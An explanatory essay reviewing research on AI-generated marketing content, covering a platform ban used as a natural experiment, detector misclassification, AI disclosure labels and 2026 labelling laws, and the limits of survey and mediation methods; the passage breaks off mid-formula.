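A sudden rule change can reduce selection bias, because the people who make the content didn't choose the change. On 18 August 2024, the Indian food delivery platform Zomato banned AI-generated pictures of dishes after customers complained that they were misleading. Its main rival, Swiggy, continued to allow them. *Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes* (Dai, Li and Telang, 2026) uses this difference to study what customers bought.

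Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change on one platform with the change on the other. If orders on Zomato rise from 100 to 112 while orders on Swiggy rise from 100 to 102, the estimated effect of the ban is 10 orders, because the method assumes that Zomato's orders would also have risen by 2 without the ban. This works only if the two platforms would have changed by the same amount without the ban, as they roughly did in the months before it.

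Dai and colleagues had purchase records for 9,723 customers from March 2024 to February 2025. After the ban, orders from Zomato restaurants rose by 10.4% and revenue by 9.3%, relative to Swiggy restaurants. Orders from customers new to a restaurant rose by 11.5%, compared with 8.1% for returning customers. This difference makes sense if people distrust pictures most when they have never tasted the food.

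Real orders are a much better outcome to measure than likes. But the 10.4% probably overstates Zomato's own gain. Suppose each company starts with 100 orders and five move from Swiggy to Zomato. Zomato then has 105 and Swiggy has 95, so the method gives a gap of 10, although Zomato gained only five. Some customers did switch. Among those who had ordered only from Swiggy in one month, the share who ordered from Zomato in the next rose from 3.67% to 4.56%.

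It is harder to say what the customers were reacting to. Major Indian newspapers covered the ban, and complaints about Swiggy's AI pictures increased on Reddit. Customers may have moved to Zomato because they read that it had banned fake pictures, even if the pictures of their favourite dishes had never changed. The effect of any discount campaign on Zomato that autumn would also have looked like an effect of the ban. The study covers nearly 59,000 restaurant listings but only two platforms, and adding more restaurants wouldn't help separate the ban's effect from that of anything else that happened to a whole platform.

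The researchers tried to test whether the pictures themselves mattered. They had no pictures from before the ban, so they ran three AI detectors on 86,128 pictures from after it. Swiggy's pictures had AI scores that were 15% to 29% higher on average. In Kolkata, Zomato's gain was largest when compared with Swiggy restaurants whose pictures looked most AI-generated, and was not statistically significant when compared with those whose pictures looked least AI-generated. This supports the idea that the pictures mattered, but the margins of error overlap widely and the result depends on the detectors being right.

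### What detector errors do to a result

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 posts, 100 of which are AI-generated. Her detector catches 80% of the AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human-made ones.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-made | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 64% of the flagged posts are really AI-made, because human-made posts are so common that even a 5% error rate produces many false alarms. About 2.3% of the unflagged posts are AI-made too. When the researcher compares the two groups, she is comparing one that is 64% AI with one that is 2.3% AI. If the errors have nothing to do with engagement, the gap she measures is

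(0.64 − 0.023) × true gap ≈ 0.62 × true gap.

An AI advantage of 10 likes would therefore look like about 6. If she knows the error rates for her own posts, she can correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.62.

Misclassification of this kind makes a real difference look smaller but doesn't reverse it or create one where none exists. Errors related to engagement can do both. The next table keeps the same numbers of posts and changes only the average number of likes each kind gets.

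| | Errors unrelated to likes | Detector flags popular human posts | Detector misses popular AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI posts, caught (80) | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| AI posts, missed (20) | 110 | 100 | 150 |
| Human posts, wrongly flagged (45) | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Human posts, not flagged (855) | 100 | 98.4 | 100 |
| True AI advantage | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Measured AI advantage | 6.2 | 12.3 | −1.1 |

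In the middle column, the detector labels some polished human writing as AI, and readers like polished writing. AI then appears to add 12 likes when it adds none. This could have happened in the LinkedIn study. In the last column, the detector labels the most human-looking AI posts as human, and those posts also get the most likes. AI then appears to do slightly worse when it actually does better. Dividing by 0.62 doesn't correct the error in either case.

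Taboola's records avoid most of these errors, but they count an image as human-made if the advertiser generated it with another AI tool and then uploaded it. Exner and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because such images would make the two groups more alike. That holds if the uploaded images performed about as well as those made with Taboola's tool. Platform staff and advertisers told them that such uploads were rare in 2023. A researcher repeating the study now could hardly assume the same, given today's choice of image generators.

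### How accurate detectors are now

The best text detectors make very few mistakes when a text is entirely human-written or entirely AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, includes a small check of two leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Both correctly classified all 200 human-written texts and every AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that current general-purpose language models can also detect AI-written text with almost no false alarms, though false alarms became more common on newer texts.

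Texts that mix human and AI writing are much harder to classify, and a good deal of marketing copy is mixed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for GPTZero when only the label "AI" counted, but the rate was about ten times higher when "mixed" and low-confidence labels counted too. The researchers couldn't estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Studies of ordinary social-media posts have the same problem.

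Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of the articles, but it labelled 108 of the 500 AI-labelled articles as human. In each disagreement one detector was wrong, and the comparison can't show which. The detectors have improved since then, but they still set different thresholds between AI-edited and human-written text.

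Image detectors are far less reliable. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors and general-purpose models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs. The ten purpose-built visual detectors caught 27.6% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, performed best, catching 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs.

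If 10% of images were AI-generated and detection errors were unrelated to engagement, the average visual detector would shrink the measured engagement gap between AI and other images to about 13% of its true size, and only about a fifth of the images it flagged would be AI-generated. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the measured gap would be about 77% of the true one. Ordinary product pictures may be easier to classify, since Yu and colleagues chose images that had mostly circulated as evidence of real events, and some were photographs with only a small edit. But Chrysidis and colleagues found that detectors became steadily worse at recognising AI images from X as the generators improved, so a detector that did well on last year's pictures may miss many of this year's.

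Some researchers identify AI content by hand. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), annotators went through TikTok and Instagram search results and noted which contained AI imagery. People can use clues that an image detector ignores, such as an account that posts only impossible animals. But they will tend to miss the AI images that look most human-made. If those images also get the most clicks, as on Taboola, hand-sorting will make AI content look less popular than it is.

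## What happens when ads are labelled as AI-generated

Unlike AI detectors, which help researchers find AI content, AI labels tell shoppers about it. The European Union and New York began requiring labels on some ads in the summer of 2026, so advertisers now have a practical reason to ask whether labels make their ads less effective.

### Lost clicks and likes

Lee and colleagues tested labels in the same Google campaign where AI-made cosmetics ads beat experts' ads. Dataïads gives an estimated click-through rate of 2.56% for the labelled AI ads and 3.73% for unlabelled human-made ads. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* puts the relative loss in click-through rate at 31.5%. According to The Decoder, the labels were "AI-generated" and "AI-edited", while Dataïads has "AI-designed" and "AI-generated".

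Because the images also differed, unlabelled AI ads are a better baseline. Those made wholly by AI had a click-through rate of 4.44%. If all the labelled ads had been wholly AI-made, the label would have reduced their clicks by 42%. If they had all been AI-edited ads, which did roughly as well as the experts' ads, the reduction would have been about 31%. The labelled ads included both kinds, so the true reduction may well be larger than the published figure.

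The 1.17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The campaign's ten versions averaged about 10,600 impressions each, and at that size the gap is nearly five times its standard error. But Google's system selected who saw each ad, so the labelled ads may have gone to different kinds of people than the unlabelled ones.

Patil and Rice reported eight studies in the *Journal of Business Research* in June 2026, using experiments and data from Meta. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, labels lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. MediaCat gives neither the wording of the labels nor the rate without them, which makes the figure hard to interpret. The labels would have cut the rate by about a fifth if it started at 10%, but by about three quarters if it started at 3%. The figure can't come from ads like the stock-photo banner that Hartmann and colleagues ran on Meta, because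 that banner's click-through rate was only 0.53%.

Losses on TikTok were much smaller. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) studied posts from before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports a loss of 7 to 8% of likes in a sample of 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Creators add the label themselves, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, so part of the drop could reflect which posts they chose to label. Carney and colleagues also found lower engagement in eight preregistered experiments, which makes selection less likely to explain the whole drop.

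Labelling ads as AI-generated doesn't hurt them in every test. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* describes a test that found no loss. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment with short videos in which disclosure raised engagement even though viewers thought less of the videos' quality.

### The same ad with and without a label

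Online experiments can hold the ad constant and change only the label. Bui (2025), in *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value*, showed 358 people an AI-made ad for an invented brand of trainers and told about half of them, chosen at random, that AI had made it. Those who were told found the ad less credible and less valuable, and were less inclined to buy the trainers. The effect was weaker among people with a favourable view of AI. When asked whether they thought the ad was AI-made, the informed group averaged 5.61 and the other group 3.65, so some people in the second group probably suspected AI anyway, and labelling might have a larger effect on an ad that nobody suspects.

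Joseph Nordqvist (2026), in *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*, reports on a *British Food Journal* paper by Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and co-authors. People who saw an AI label on a food picture thought the picture less authentic and the seller less hard-working, expected the food to taste worse, and were less willing to buy it. The difference was larger when the food cost more than usual. Participants apparently treated the picture as evidence about the kitchen, since a label can't change how a dish tastes. However, they were responding to scenarios, so the experiments didn't measure actual purchases.

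In *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work*, Christian Nordqvist (2026) summarises two experiments by Choi and Magee on emotional video ads. Disclosing the use of AI made the videos seem eerier, which weakened viewers' emotional response and lowered their opinion of the ad. The reaction was milder when AI suited the ad's theme, because viewers took the oddities as part of the idea. When it didn't, they were more likely to suspect the advertiser of using AI to save money.

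A company may be able to limit the harm from an AI label by explaining what the AI did. *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an ad for a backpack from an invented brand, TrailMate. Before seeing the ad, some of the 326 participants read, "The ad you're about to see was created entirely by Generative AI." Others read the same sentence followed by a list of the AI's tasks: analysing market reports to find a concept, writing the text and making the images. The ad scored 4.37 on a seven-point scale with the short statement and 4.74 with the detailed one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

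A second experiment, with 269 people, made the two statements equally long and added a group that read no statement. The ad scored 4.33 with no statement, 4.34 with the vague one and 4.44 with the detailed one. Disclosure did not visibly lower the score, but with about 90 people per group, the margin of error on each difference is about half a point, so a modest drop could have gone undetected.

Le and colleagues nonetheless conclude that clear disclosure helps. In their analysis, the detailed statement raised opinions of the ad by 0.36 points compared with no statement, because people found the explanation clearer and so trusted how the company had made the ad. Yet the total difference between the two groups was only 0.11 points. Either something else about the statement cancelled most of the gain, or people who liked the ad gave higher ratings on every question.

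Two further experiments varied the reason for disclosure. Detail in the disclosure helped more when the company presented its statement as a response to public concern than as its own initiative. Detail also made people more willing to click when a mock badge indicated that the ad had passed a check under the EU's AI law. The clicks were hypothetical, since participants only said whether they would press a "Learn More" button.

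### Effort, authenticity or eeriness

These studies offer rival explanations for the same loss. One is that the label signals low effort, so shoppers infer that the company also puts little effort into its bags. Another is that the ad seems less authentic, because shoppers stop treating the picture as a record of something real. A third is eeriness, meaning that shoppers feel uneasy about an almost human figure showing feelings it can't have.

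Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Patil and Rice found a larger loss for handmade products, which fits the effort explanation, but buyers of handmade goods presumably also care about authenticity. The same goes for expensive food. In Choi and Magee's experiments, viewers found the videos eerie and also suspected cost-cutting.

The best evidence that perceived effort matters comes from Carney and colleagues, who found that the loss disappeared when viewers thought the AI tool, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters, was complex and took effort to use. According to their abstract, the label weakened viewers' sense of a personal bond with the creator, partly because the creator seemed to have made less effort, while general dislike of AI and worries about quality didn't explain the loss. This may not apply to a banner for a backpack, since few people feel a personal bond with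 the company selling it.

Most of the other evidence comes from studies that ask people to rate effort, authenticity or eeriness, then check which ratings fall along with interest in the product. This is a weak test because someone who dislikes an ad tends to mark it down on everything. A stronger test would change one possible cause at a time. Suppose the backpack company runs an ad with a generated picture of a hiker wearing its bag, and an AI label lowers the ad's click-through rate. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the company then makes a further change.

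| Change | Effort | Authenticity | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label adds that a designer spent two days on the picture | Smaller loss | Same loss | Same loss |
| The label adds that staff checked the picture against the real bag | Same loss | Smaller loss | Same loss |
| The picture shows the bag without the hiker | Same loss | Same loss | Smaller loss |
| A real photo replaces the picture, labelled "taken in ten seconds" | Similar loss | No loss | No loss |

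The changes don't perfectly separate effort from authenticity. Two days of work by a designer may also make a picture seem more authentic, and checking the picture against the bag takes some effort. But the last row is hard to explain by anything except effort, because the picture is a real photograph of a real person.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives different duties to companies that supply AI systems and those that use them professionally. Suppliers must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read but shoppers won't necessarily see. Suppliers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

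Advertisers must visibly disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble something existing, such as a person, product or place, and that people would wrongly take to be genuine or true. In its official guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and its examples include consumer goods and realistic AI-generated people. The generated picture of the backpack on a wet mountain path would therefore probably need a label, while a picture of a dragon wearing the backpack probably wouldn't.

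The Act requires labels on AI-generated text only when it informs the public on matters of public interest, so ordinary product descriptions shouldn't need them. Artistic and satirical works may disclose deep fakes less prominently, but advertisements may not, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

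New York's law is narrower. Bill S8420, which amended section 396-b of the General Business Law, requires advertisers "to disclose the use of a synthetic performer", according to the New York State Senate's summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) describes a synthetic performer as a digital figure, made or modified with generative AI or other software, that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The generated hiker would need a conspicuous disclosure, but a generated picture of the bag alone would not.

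New York's synthetic performer disclosure law took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies whether or not the ad is misleading (Croke Fairchild, *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026). A first violation can cost $1,000 and each later one $5,000 (Cooley, *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, 2026). The law exempts audio-only ads and ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words (Hunton, *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”*).

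### Will mandatory labels make advertising less effective?

It is tempting to go straight from Lee and colleagues' 31.5% to a prediction that these laws will cut the performance of AI ads by a third. That argument needs six premises:

1. The laws put labels on most AI-made ads.
2. Shoppers notice the labels.
3. Shoppers who notice a label click less because it mentions AI.
4. The loss is as large when most ads have labels as when only a few do.
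5. The lost clicks disappear instead of moving to unlabelled ads.
6. The loss lasts.

In the EU, most ads with realistic AI-generated pictures should carry a label if advertisers comply with the rules. AI-generated ad text does not need a label, and New York requires one only for ads with artificial people.

Whether shoppers notice a label depends on its design. In the MediaScience test, 49% of viewers were aware that AI had been used when a text label stayed on screen, 46% when a short text label appeared early, and only 38% when the label was an icon. Yet viewers preferred icons, and the EU has published icons that advertisers can use free of charge. If a label reduces clicks by 30% among people who notice it, and 38% notice, the average reduction is about 11%. Low awareness may also partly explain why MediaScience found no harm from labelling.

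Any label on an ad takes up space and attention. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, tracked people's eyes and found that AI labels attract early glances and draw attention away from the sales message. An irrelevant label, such as "Photographed in Scotland", might do the same. A company could find out by testing an AI label against an irrelevant one of the same size. If the AI label lowered clicks by 10% and the irrelevant one by 6%, the mention of AI would account for only about 4 points of the loss. A comparison of labelled with unlabelled ads, like the one on Google, can't separate the effect of mentioning AI from the effect of adding a label.

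There is good evidence that mentioning AI also matters outside advertising. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people judged identical paintings labelled either "AI-generated" or "human-created". The paintings labelled "AI-generated" scored lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. Since both versions had a label, distraction by the label can't explain the difference, but the "human-created" label may have raised scores as well. Kerim and colleagues also found that wording that suggested more automation harmed people's attitudes more.

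The premises that labels are common and that they reduce clicks are much less certain. Suppose 100 shoppers each click on one of two backpack ads, and each ad gets 50 clicks when neither is labelled. If only one is labelled, it gets 40 clicks and the other gets 60. The labelled ad then has 33% fewer clicks than its rival, although the label reduced its clicks by only 20%, because the rival gained the clicks it lost. If both ads are labelled, each might get 50 clicks again. In that case, labelling hurts a company whose rivals don't label their ads but doesn't affect advertising as a whole.

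Unlabelled ads may also gain trust. Once viewers are used to seeing labels on generated pictures, they may take the absence of a label as a sign that a picture is a photograph. This would benefit honest photographers, but also advertisers who illegally omit labels. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes related research in which people trusted AI-written content less when they believed that only some of the content around it was AI-made. A feed with a few labelled ads is mixed in this way, but the loss of trust could shrink as AI spreads and nearly every ad carries a label. A researcher could test this by showing different groups feeds with labels on 10%, 50% or 90% of the ads and comparing clicks on labelled and unlabelled ads.

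Nobody knows whether the loss lasts. Le and colleagues measured responses to a single exposure, and in a later summary, Kunz, Le and colleagues ask what will happen once consumers stop noticing disclosure badges. Magee suggests that AI could become routine, as computer-generated imagery did after first attracting attention for its novelty. That is plausible, but people could also learn to use the labels to skip ads.

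The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a company will probably lose some clicks if it puts a noticeable AI label on its ad while competing ads have none. It isn't enough to predict what would happen if all AI-generated ads had to be labelled.

### The start dates as natural experiments

Researchers can use a rule change, such as Zomato's ban on AI food pictures, as a natural experiment. Carney and colleagues did this with TikTok's disclosure policy. Article 50 and New York's law both took effect within the past six months, and no published study appears to have used either one this way.

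Google's rules offer a promising way to compare how people respond to the same ad with and without a visible AI label. If an advertiser declares that AI made or edited an ad, people anywhere can find this out in a panel behind a three-dot menu, but few are likely to open it. In the EU, India and New York, a visible label also appears on the ad itself, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*. The same ad could therefore have a visible label in New York but not in New Jersey.

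A researcher could compare how click-through rates changed in the two states, using difference-in-differences as Dai and colleagues did. These figures are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made ads, New York | 1.00% | 0.85% | −0.15 |
| AI-made ads, New Jersey | 1.00% | 0.95% | −0.05 |
| Human-made ads, New York | 1.00% | 1.01% | +0.01 |
| Human-made ads, New Jersey | 1.00% | 0.98% | −0.02 |

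The click-through rate for AI-made ads fell by 0.10 percentage points in New York relative to New Jersey, while the rate for human-made ads rose by 0.03. Using the human-made ads as a further control would raise the estimated loss to 0.13 points. That would be right if something unrelated to the law had raised clicks on every ad in New York. But if shoppers trusted unlabelled ads more because others had labels, the law also caused the 0.03-point rise, and subtracting it would overstate the loss for AI-made ads. Plain text ads could help distinguish between these explanations, since labels on pictures should hardly affect them. If the click-through rate for text ads also rose by 0.03 points, something other than the labels probably caused the rise.

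Advertisers can undermine the comparison by changing their ads. A company that replaces its AI-generated hiker with a real one in June drops out of the AI group, and the companies that keep theirs may be those with the best generated pictures. Following only ads that ran unchanged in both states would avoid this. The start date is also unclear. New York's law had applied since 9 June, but Google introduced its label setting gradually during July, according to its *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026).

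The EU's rules allow another comparison, because deep fakes made before 2 August need no label even if they run afterwards, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A researcher could compare pictures that an advertiser generated in late July with pictures that the same advertiser generated in early August, if both sets ran in the same weeks of autumn. But an advertiser who knew the date might have hurried to generate her most important pictures in July, and those might have attracted more clicks with or without a label.

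## Surveys and online experiments on purchase intention

Researchers who study social-media marketing usually measure purchase intention in one of two ways. Some give everyone the same questionnaire about AI content and buying. Others show each person one of two mock ads, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' answers.

### One questionnaire for everything

Suppose the backpack company asks its followers how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I trust this brand's AI-made ads" and "I intend to buy from this brand". It uses three or four similar statements for each idea, because the average of several answers is more reliable than a single answer. Researchers call each set of statements a scale.

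*Does AI Advertising Persuade or Scaffold?*, a recent study, used scales to measure advertising effectiveness, perceived value, trust, the level of AI use and purchase intention. Its published statistics imply a sample of about 410 people. All the scales correlated positively with one another, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The usual next step is a structural equation model, which has two parts. The measurement part treats each answer as a reflection of something nobody can observe directly, such as trust, plus some error. The structural part links these hidden quantities with arrows, for example

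intention = *b*₁ × trust + *b*₂ × value + everything else.

Software finds the values of *b*₁ and *b*₂ that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

*Uncovering the influence of social media marketing activities* shows how researchers read such a model, although it is a questionnaire study of young people and organic cosmetics, not AI. The arrow from a brand's social-media marketing to the perceived quality of its products has a coefficient of 0.726, and the arrow from quality to purchase intention has a coefficient of 0.279. Multiplying them gives 0.20, so someone who rates the marketing one standard deviation higher should, by this route, score 0.20 standard deviations higher on intention. The model has six such routes, which add up to 0.59. The researchers accepted all eight of their hypotheses and wrote that the marketing "affects" the other variables.

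The data support the weaker claim that people who rate the marketing highly also tend to say they will buy. The backpack company could use such data to find out which customers distrust AI ads, for instance. But a survey that asks only about AI ads gives no baseline from human-made ads. People who like a brand's AI ads may be keener to buy than people who don't, even if all of them would have been keener still after seeing a photograph instead.

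The correlations may also be too high. Some respondents give high ratings to every item, and people who are in a good mood or fond of the brand will rate both its ads and its bags more highly. Similar wording has the same effect, since "I trust this brand's ads" and "I would happily buy from this brand" both partly measure whether a person likes the brand. If general goodwill accounts for half of the variation in each of two scores, and they share nothing else, they will correlate at 0.5. That is close to the lowest correlation in the AI advertising study, whose researchers suggest allowing for such method effects in future work.

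Researchers call this common method bias, and many check for it with Harman's single-factor test. The test measures the share of the variation in all the answers that a single factor can explain, and researchers usually consider a share below 40% or 50% acceptable. The share was 27.78% in *Chatbot-aided product purchases among Generation Z* and 37.4% in *The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)*, and both teams concluded that the bias was not a serious concern.

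That is a very easy test to pass. If a questionnaire has *k* questions and every pair of answers correlates at *r*, the first factor's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

If 20 questions all correlate with each other at 0.35, a single factor explains 38% of the variance, which is below the usual 50% limit in Harman's test. A questionnaire could therefore pass even if goodwill produced every correlation. *The Mediating Role of AI Ethics Awareness*, a survey of Saudi nursing students' attitudes to AI, passed Harman's test, but a stricter check found a significant method effect (p = 0.001), which the researchers had to adjust for.

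Even perfect measurement wouldn't establish the direction of causation. *How AI disclosure influences consumers' purchase intention toward AI-generated Chinese ethnic-minority fashion* uses a common framework from environmental psychology in which a stimulus changes a person's inner state, which then changes behaviour. The stimulus is the clothes and the notice that AI designed them, and the response is purchase intention. This order is reasonable, but it comes from the theory. The influence could also run the other way, since a shopper who already wants a jacket may persuade herself that it is authentic.

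A good statistical fit doesn't show which variable causes which. Suppose ad quality and trust correlate at 0.6, trust and purchase intention at 0.5, and quality and intention at 0.3. A model in which quality creates trust and trust creates intention fits perfectly, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The reverse model, in which wanting the product makes people trust the ad and then think it well made, fits equally well, as does a model in which trust produces both of the others.

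### Two mock ads and a random draw

In an experiment with mock ads, participants are randomly assigned the ads they see, so their existing fondness for a brand can't affect which ads they get. If the groups' purchase intentions then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the ads or from the labels on them, as in the disclosure experiments with invented trainers and backpacks. Many of these experiments use a single pair of ads, though, so the result may not extend to others.

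MarketingNews' *Las imágenes publicitarias creadas con IA generan menos intención de compra* (2026) reports three online experiments by Ziyou Jiang and Xingqiu Lou comparing human-made and AI-generated product images. Participants found the AI images less novel and more unsettling, and their purchase intention was lower for products shown with them. They responded better to AI images of products they could judge from specifications, such as a bag's weight and volume, than to AI images of products they had to try. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much these differences would matter to a shop.

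The main weakness of such experiments is that participants are paid to look at the ad, while most people in a real feed scroll past. Suppose the AI-made backpack ad makes 6% of scrollers stop, and 8% of those who stop click on it. The human-made ad makes only 4% stop, but 10% of those click. An online experiment, where everyone stops, would correctly find that the human-made ad gets more clicks from people who look at it, 10% against 8%. But in the feed, where the company pays to advertise, the AI-made ad gets more clicks, 0.48% of scrollers against 0.40%.

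Participants may also guess what the study is about. Someone who reads that AI made an ad and then answers six questions about trust and authenticity can easily work out that the researcher expects her to mind. Her answers also don't commit her to buying anything, so she can say she would pay $60 for a backpack even if she doesn't have $60.

### Why a mediation analysis does not prove a mechanism

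Most of these studies also offer an explanation for their results. Bui reported that telling people of AI's role in an ad made them less inclined to buy the trainers by lowering credibility. *Value-dependent and empathy-mediated* gives a more elaborate explanation, based on two experiments with 152 and 186 people. Practical AI-generated content engaged people by helping them understand another's point of view, while entertaining content engaged them by letting them share a feeling. Disclosing AI's role strengthened the first effect and weakened the second.

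Such claims come from mediation analysis. The researcher estimates how much the label changes credibility (*a*) and how much purchase intention differs between people who saw the same version but rated its credibility one point apart (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the part of the label's effect on purchase intention supposedly caused by the change in credibility, and the rest is the direct effect.

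Random assignment protects the estimate of the label's effect on credibility (*a*) from confounding, but not the estimate of credibility's effect on purchase intention (*b*), because only exposure to the label was randomized. Suppose the label lowers credibility by 1 point and separately lowers purchase intention by 0.5 points, while credibility has no influence on intention. If cheerful participants give higher ratings on both questions, people within each group who rate credibility one point higher might also rate their intention half a point higher. The analysis would then estimate the loss through credibility as 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 points, which is the whole drop in intention, even though credibility caused none of it.

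A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Measuring credibility before intention wouldn't correct it either, because the cheerful participants were cheerful throughout the study. As with effort and authenticity, a better test would vary credibility directly, for instance by adding an independent laboratory's check of the bag's weight to half of the ads with the AI label and half of those without it. A mediation analysis is best treated as a suggestion about what to vary in the next experiment.

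### AI commercials against real ones

Adam Peruta of Syracuse University and the research firm Ipsos ran a larger study that used finished video ads instead of mock-ups. According to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), they took commercials from ten brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, all made before 2021 to ensure that generative AI had played no part. According to Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), the researchers used Google's Gemini to infer a possible brief from each 30-second commercial and turn it into a new idea and a list of shots. They then generated the competing ad with OpenAI's Sora 2. They sometimes needed several attempts to get a usable video, but they didn't edit it.

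The 20 ads were shown to 3,000 US consumers in a setting designed to be as distracting as real life. The human-made ads scored 14% higher than the AI-generated ones on Ipsos' index of short-term sales effect and 17% higher on its index of long-term brand strength. More people also found them entertaining (55% against 48%), unique (52% against 47%) and eye-catching (56% against 52%).

The reported size of the gap varies slightly. Greenwood (2026) writes in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that the AI ads were 14% weaker in the short term. Syracuse University puts the human-made ads 11 points above the benchmark and the AI ads 5 below. If the benchmark is 100, the scores are 111 and 95, so the AI ads were 14% weaker than the human-made ones, and the human-made ads were 17% stronger than the AI ones.

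In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research*, Peruta (2026) stresses that the AI ads did worse even though customers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The published figures on whether they could tell also differ. Ipsos reports that 25% of those who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University gives 13%, and the same share for people who saw a human-made ad. Suspicion of AI could hardly explain the AI ads' worse results if the shares were equal, but it might explain some of the gap if they were 25% for the AI ads and 13% for the others. In either case, 40% of all viewers were unsure, so many may have had a vague suspicion.

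The ads differed in more than who made them, though Peruta says that was the only difference. Some viewers had probably seen the real commercials before, and familiarity helps people remember which brand an ad was for, which the indices partly measure. The real commercials were also the finished work of professional teams, while nobody was allowed to repair the AI films. Gemini derived each brief from the human-made ad, so that ad was bound to fit the brief. The study is good evidence that an unedited AI film did worse in early 2026 than a big brand's own commercial. It offers little guidance to a company whose designers would edit the AI's work, or to one that could never afford such a commercial.

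The result seems to conflict with the live tests, in which AI images usually drew at least as many clicks as professional work, but the studies differ in nearly every respect.

| | Peruta and Ipsos | Instagram test reported by INFORMS | Google test by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Brand commercials | Still images | Still images |
| How people made the AI ads | Gemini and Sora 2, without editing | A system that learned from nine rounds of clicks | Image models, wholly AI-made |
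| Baseline | Major brands' own commercials | A professional designer | Experts' cosmetics ads |
| Outcome | Survey index | Click-through rate | Click-through rate |
| Result | Human-made ads 14% and 17% ahead | AI images 51% ahead at first, later 4% | AI images up to 19% ahead |

All three results could be right, because an ad can win clicks without leaving a lasting memory of the brand. The type of ad may also matter. Ipsos found that AI did best with plain product ads that present a problem and its solution, such as those for Febreze, and worst with stories and emotion. Most display ads are plain product ads. But in the lab part of the cosmetics study, wholly AI-made ads scored well on emotional connection, according to The Decoder. To find out which difference matters, a researcher could run Peruta's ten pairs as live video ads or put Lee and colleagues' images through Ipsos' survey.

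Participants' opinions about AI are a poor guide to its effects. When asked to compare ads made with and without AI in general, 46% of participants said those made without it were more emotionally engaging and 18% said the opposite, though nobody had told them for certain which kind they had just watched. According to Greenwood, most people who learned that their ad was AI-generated said this didn't change their view of the brand. But experiments that randomly add an AI label often find that it lowers opinions. Self-reports can miss this effect because people who see the label can't observe what they would have thought of the brand without it.

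### A meta-analysis of 440 effects

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people, comparing responses to AI with responses to humans. It found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation) of −0.21. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the AI group would score about 0.3 points lower. A randomly chosen person from the AI group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 44% of the time.

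Most online experiments are too small to study an effect of this size. A researcher needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but Bui's study had 358 in total.

The average also conceals enormous variation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to −0.14, which describes how precisely the researchers know the average. The prediction interval, which describes where the true effect in a new study is likely to fall, runs from about −1.20 to 0.78. It comes from

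−0.21 ± 1.97 × √(τ² + SE²),

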